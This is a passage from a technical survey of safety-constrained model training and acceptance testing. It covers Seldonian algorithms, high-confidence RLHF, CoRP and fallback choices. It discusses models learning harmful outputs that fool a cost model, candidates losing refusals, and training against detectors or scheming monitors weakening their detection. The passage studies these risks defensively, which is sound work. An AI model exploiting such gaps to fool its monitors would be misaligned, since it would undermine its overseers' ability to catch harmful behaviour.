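Thomas and colleagues tried a Seldonian algorithm on simulated insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never chose such doses in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment safely with three to six months of data. Its guarantee covers only the models it returns, so, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, it can't regulate a model that another algorithm has already trained.

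### A version for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied this design to language models. They used human judgements to train a reward model, which scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to maximise the reward while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below a limit. They made the margin larger than the final test requires because a score that training has optimised tends to look too good. The final test computes its confidence bound from the average cost on separate prompts.

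In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, Chittepu and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost without a margin or a final test. Safe RLHF broke the two strictest of the five limits they tried, while their method met all five, but they ran each comparison only once. In another experiment, they ran their method 30 times on a smaller model with δ = 0.1, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. Thirty runs without a violation are just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence, if the runs are independent. But every candidate passed the final test, so these results are more informative about cautious training than about the value of rejecting candidates.

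The guarantee is limited because the same cost model is used in both training and testing. Testing on new prompts guards against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against the possibility that the language model may have learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless. In an encouraging separate check on 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts.

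### CoRP and the choice of fallback

*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) describes CoRP, a method that proposes updates using one group of examples and validates them on another. CoRP adds random noise to a model's weights 500 times, scores each altered model on a task, and combines the best alterations into candidate updates. A candidate passes validation only if it corrects enough answers to outweigh those it breaks and the lower confidence bound on its accuracy gain is above zero. If no candidate passes, CoRP returns the original model.

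Across five models and five tasks, the average score rose from 41.9 to 50.0. In most of the maths comparisons, CoRP also caused fewer negative flips than choosing the best single alteration. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci credit this to the validation step, but the test measures only the task the update is meant to improve, so a candidate that lost its refusals could still pass. They suggest extending the test to protect other abilities. Testing many candidates on the same second group could also bring back some of the selection bias that Sunaryono designed BRIDGE to reduce.

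Keeping the current model is a poor fallback if earlier updates have already damaged it. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examined this with AI agents that edited programs, not weights. In 25 of 432 cases, neither the current program nor either of the two proposed edits passed all the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one in place in 14 of these cases and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three series of edits, so they aren't independent. Going back to the original program gave a correct one in all 25 cases. A developer who updates a model repeatedly should therefore keep an older version that passed thorough tests, and include the current model in each new test.

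### When a second safeguard adds little

How much an acceptance test adds after constrained training depends on what the two have in common.

| Shared by training and test | The test can still detect | The test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and measure | Training that missed its own target | Overfitting to the examples |
| Measure, but not examples | Overfitting to the examples | Behaviour that fools the measure |
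| Kinds of input, but not measure | Behaviour that fooled the training measure | Side effects on other kinds of input |

Even a separate measure can lose its independence if developers use its results to guide training. For example, a developer might read the answers that failed the test, add similar examples to the training data and train again. This may be a good way to fix the model, but the developer then needs a different test to judge it.

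Training against one detector can also weaken another. In the example from the start of this section, suppose the developer has two detectors that make independent mistakes, and each passes 95% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. If the developer uses both only for testing, about 0.5% of accepted models are bad. Suppose instead that training against the first detector halves the share of bad candidates to 5%, but the remaining bad candidates pass that detector 90% of the time. If the second detector still passes only 20% of them, 1.0% of accepted models are bad. If training has also raised that rate to 60%, 3.1% are bad.

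A developer could estimate this spillover by training an experimental model against one detector and checking whether the others get worse at finding the remaining misbehaviour. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests a similar experiment, but warns that the result might not carry over to situations none of the monitors measured.

Which measures to use in training can also depend on the kind of failure. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training against careless work and cheating on tasks more than training against scheming. It argues that if developers catch a model scheming, they should probably not deploy it.
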